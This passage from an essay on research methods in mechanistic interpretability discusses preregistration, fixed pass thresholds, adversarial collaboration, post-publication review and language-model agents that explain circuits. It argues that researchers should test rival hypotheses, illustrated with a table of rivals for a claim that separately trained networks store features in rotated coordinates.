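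Nanda advises researchers who are writing up their results to ask again what other hypotheses could explain the results and which experiments would distinguish between the explanations. In ecology this might be too late, because the missing experiment could take another field season. An interpretability researcher usually still has the network and can often run the experiment within days. The greater danger is that, after months of working with one explanation, the researcher will no longer see why the experiment is necessary.

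## What would make testing rivals routine?

Researchers who have spent months on one explanation need something besides their own judgement to remind them of rival explanations. They could publish their predictions before the experiment, agree on a test with people who disagree with them, invite criticism after publication, or have software propose and test hypotheses. Most of these ideas come from other fields, and few of their inventors had rival mechanisms in mind.

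### Publishing the plan first

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists adopted it after large projects repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. In a 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. This was partly because researchers could try several reasonable ways of analysing their data and report the one that gave a significant result.

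Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this problem is worse in behavioural experiments on language models. Vaccaro's example is anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of one experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could choose versions that show human-like anchoring or none.

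John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense used to limit how many versions anyone could try. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones.

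A researcher could also try everything first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Researchers can lie about this, but their answers stay on record and others may later check them. Vaccaro argues that compulsory registration need not discourage accidental discoveries, because researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. A surprising result becomes more credible if a registered follow-up confirms it.

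Most of this also applies to the study of network internals, where the choices concern ablation more than prompts. Three replacement values, two units of ablation (components or connections), two measures of the output and four sets of prompts give 48 ways to score one circuit. If each had an independent 5% chance of favouring a false explanation, the chance that at least one did would be 91%. The real figure would be lower because scores of the same circuit are related, but a reader who sees only one score can't tell how many others the researchers computed.

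The requirement to register before collecting data is harder to transfer. In Vaccaro's template, researchers confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but anyone can download an open network and look inside it at any time. Researchers could instead register predictions about something that doesn't exist yet, such as copies of a small network trained later from new random starting points. For a model that is too expensive to retrain, new prompts are probably the best substitute.

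Researchers can preregister a hypothesis without testing it against a rival. If Wang and colleagues had registered their prediction that an extra sentence about Mary would confuse GPT-2 small, readers would have known that nobody had adjusted it afterwards. The result still wouldn't have ruled out the possibility that the model was counting names. Vaccaro's template covers the hypotheses, the measurements and the rule for interpreting them, but a researcher could complete it without thinking of a rival. It needs a field for what each rival predicts.

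Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI venues don't require preregistration, and that preregistration workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. Elsewhere, researchers who have used preregistration report more stress and longer projects, but overall they recommend it.

### Fixing the pass mark

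A researcher can also fix in advance only the score an explanation has to reach. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four such thresholds before analysing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that had learned to check strings of brackets. The explanation was a copy of the network annotated with the role of each part. McCann then tested whether it held for four other networks that had learned the same task from different starting points.

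| What had to match | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Divergence below 0.0001 | 0.00017, fail | Three pass, one fails |
| Weights | Largest error below 0.001 | 0, pass | 0.26 to 0.30, all fail |
| Effects of patching components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996, pass | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
| Effects of ablating components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997, pass | The same measurement as for patching |

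McCann acknowledges that the three passes in the original network are trivial. The weights matched because the explanation was a copy of them. McCann had planned to predict the effects of patching with attribution patching, a quick estimate based on how the output responds to tiny changes. Its correlation with the measured effects was negative in three of five networks and only 0.59 in the best. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which add up the responses along the path from the average activation to the normal one. This total is mathematically equal to the effect of the ablation, so the new prediction could hardly fail.

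A fixed threshold therefore means little unless the researcher also fixes what the number measures. McCann disclosed the replacement, so readers can see the problem. But McCann calls a change in the training method the project's only deviation from its original plan, although the paper also describes changes to the predictor, the type of explanation and the number of test samples.

The failures were more informative. Attribution patching failed, which showed that this common shortcut can be badly wrong in a fully trained network. McCann found the same in Pythia-70m, where its correlation with the measured effects was only 0.05. The test on outputs failed narrowly, mostly because the network spread its probability between neighbouring depths when counting how deeply the brackets were nested. McCann reported this as a near miss and did not change the threshold. The failures in the other four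 networks led to a new hypothesis that separately trained networks store the same features in rotated coordinates.

Setting thresholds takes very little effort, but it doesn't supply rival hypotheses. McCann did test a decoy, a copy of the network that confused neighbouring depths, and its output error was 977 times the real network's. But nobody would have proposed the decoy as an explanation. A rival algorithm with the right outputs would pass the output test as easily as the true one.

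### Agreeing on a test with the other side

The working-memory project that Del Pin and colleagues describe was an adversarial collaboration. Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, ran a larger one. They worked with a neutral team to register conflicting predictions, and the team then recorded the brain activity of 256 people. The results, published in 2025, matched some predictions of each theory and contradicted important predictions of both.

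A collaboration could also have helped in the disputes over small networks, especially with the compact proofs for the coset account. Modular addition would be a good place to try one. The researchers who distinguished clocks from pizzas and those who think that both kinds of network use pizzas could train several hundred new networks and repeat the test with a single circle. They would have to decide beforehand what to conclude from a result between the clock's prediction and the pizza's, which is quite likely if the networks mix the two methods. The experiment would take little compute, but the groups would need time to negotiate and would have to accept that the result might go against them.

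### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after a paper appears. They propose a platform where researchers could post criticisms, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on, and if any of these proved false, people following the claim would get a warning.

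Much of this criticism already exists, scattered across forums and social media. For example, Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment by someone who tested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. Someone who read only the original circuit paper would not see that comment.

Their proposed guidelines include four red flags for auditors:

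- The evidence consists of attractive pictures or selected cases, with no attempt to falsify the claim.
- Human judgement is the main way of validating the explanation.
- Changes outside the proposed circuit affect the behaviour about as much as changes inside it.
- The study omits or misinterprets standard benchmarks.

These four red flags would catch many artefacts and some mistakes about where a computation happens, but a study could avoid them all without comparing its algorithm with another. Elsewhere in their guidelines, Lan and colleagues recommend testing alternative hypotheses. Failing to name any rival would be a sensible addition to the red flags.

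They also built a simple tool that has a language model check a written explanation for seven kinds of evidence. They tried it on a toy account of the indirect-object circuit. The account met most of the criteria, but lacked evidence that the circuit was stable across random starting points or that the researcher had explored the alternatives when two components tied for removal. Exploring ties could reveal a second circuit that works equally well, but not a second algorithm for the same circuit.

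The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues accept that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for small contributions. They answer the objection that it is too early for standards by saying the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision. They warn that passing a checklist doesn't make a study correct. A checklist could easily become a formality, as could the disclosure section that Lin and Liu want.

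### Can agents do it?

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, automated part of the work with HyVE, a language-model agent that explains a circuit after someone has located it. For each component, HyVE:

1. plans and runs observations of the component's activations
2. proposes a hypothesis about what the component does
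3. designs and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis
4. returns to step 2 if the result refutes it, with a limit of three rounds

It then labels each component with one of five types and describes the task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues tested it on 84 small transformers with known mechanisms, which together had 163 components to explain. They left out the indirect-object task because the agents might have memorized the published answer.

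| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

In a smaller sample checked by hand, the three proprietary models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. Human raters scored each plan from 0 to 2 for whether the experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41 and Claude's 1.24. GPT-5.4's code often failed, however. Newer models may write better code, but that wouldn't guarantee better experiments.

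Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six, but Gemini only one, although it had been the best at describing tasks in the small networks. Gemini often described a component as helping to produce the answer because the component's activations reflected the answer. An agent that had to list rival explanations might have tested the obvious one, that the component reflects the answer but has no effect on it.

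HyVE's instructions call for one hypothesis at a time, and for a new one only after a refutation. This is what Chamberlin called the method of the working hypothesis. If the intervention gives the expected result, HyVE accepts the hypothesis and moves on to the next component without checking whether another hypothesis would predict the same result.

In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a component in a small network seemed to detect the letter x. HyVE swapped the component's output between an x and another letter, and the network responded as predicted. But the network would have responded the same way if the component had recorded which letter was present, rather than only detecting x. An earlier observation had already made this rival explanation unlikely, because the component's outputs for the other letters were almost identical. HyVE had that evidence only by luck, since its procedure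 did not require a check for rival explanations.

To use multiple working hypotheses, an agent would have to propose several hypotheses before testing any, including one that the result is an artefact and one that combines other hypotheses. It would list what each hypothesis predicts for each experiment, discard experiments that couldn't distinguish between the hypotheses, and run the rest. It would keep every hypothesis the results didn't rule out and report which ones it couldn't tell apart. This would use more computation, and the agent would still need good experiments and working code. Different agents could also defend different hypotheses, as in an adversarial collaboration, though agents built on the same model might all overlook the same possibility.

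Khan and colleagues mention several other interpretability agents from 2026, including one by Tal Haklay and colleagues that also proposes and tests hypotheses about circuit components. Khan and colleagues' descriptions are too brief to show whether any of these agents develops rival hypotheses in parallel.

### A table of rivals

Authors could make a comparison visible by including a short table in the paper. It would need:

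- the claim, stated precisely enough to be false
- its rivals, including an artefact and a mixture, with a note of which ones the authors added after seeing the results
- what each explanation predicts for each experiment, as a number if possible
- the results
- the rivals that remain, and an experiment that would separate them

McCann's claim about rotated features is a useful example. McCann tested it on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, each trained from a different random starting point. In the main test, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy was used to reconstruct another copy's activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. McCann didn't present the results as a table of rival hypotheses, so all the rivals here were proposed after the results.

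| Explanation | Autoencoder used directly | Autoencoder used after rotation | Best match between feature directions | Are features active on the same inputs after rotation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, same coordinates | Works | Works | High | Yes |
| **Same features, randomly rotated (the claim)** | Fails | Works | Below 0.2 | Yes |
| Some features shared, randomly rotated | Fails | Works | Below 0.2 | Partly |
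| Different features, but activations with a similar spread | Fails | Works | Below 0.2 | Weakly, if at all |
| *Result* | Below 0 from the third layer on | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers | Correlation of 0.25 to 0.44 |

The direct test rules out the same-coordinates explanation, at least from the third layer on. The test after rotation doesn't distinguish between the other three. In the small bracket network, the autoencoder scored 0.98 to 0.99 on rotated activations, but it also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and spread as real activations. It can evidently reconstruct almost any data with the right spread, whether or not the features are the same.

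The last column is more useful. Before rotation, the features' activity in different copies was almost uncorrelated, so the rotation clearly helps. But after rotation, no layer had much more than half of its features reach a correlation of 0.5. For Pythia-70m, "some features shared" seems to fit better than McCann's conclusion that rotation accounts for most of the difference between the copies.

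None of the three remaining explanations predicts how closely the feature directions match. The match is measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, so even the best match among several thousand random directions should be below 0.2. The match should therefore have been that low after a random rotation, but it was above 0.9. McCann uses the high match to argue that the usual measure of similarity is misleading, which may be true but doesn't explain why the match is so high.

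The match between the copies' feature directions could be an artefact. If their autoencoders started from the same random numbers, the directions might have stayed close to where they began. Someone could test this by retraining the autoencoders from different starting points. If the match falls below 0.2, the artefact explains it, and the copies may still differ by a random rotation. If it stays near 0.9, the rotation claim is false.
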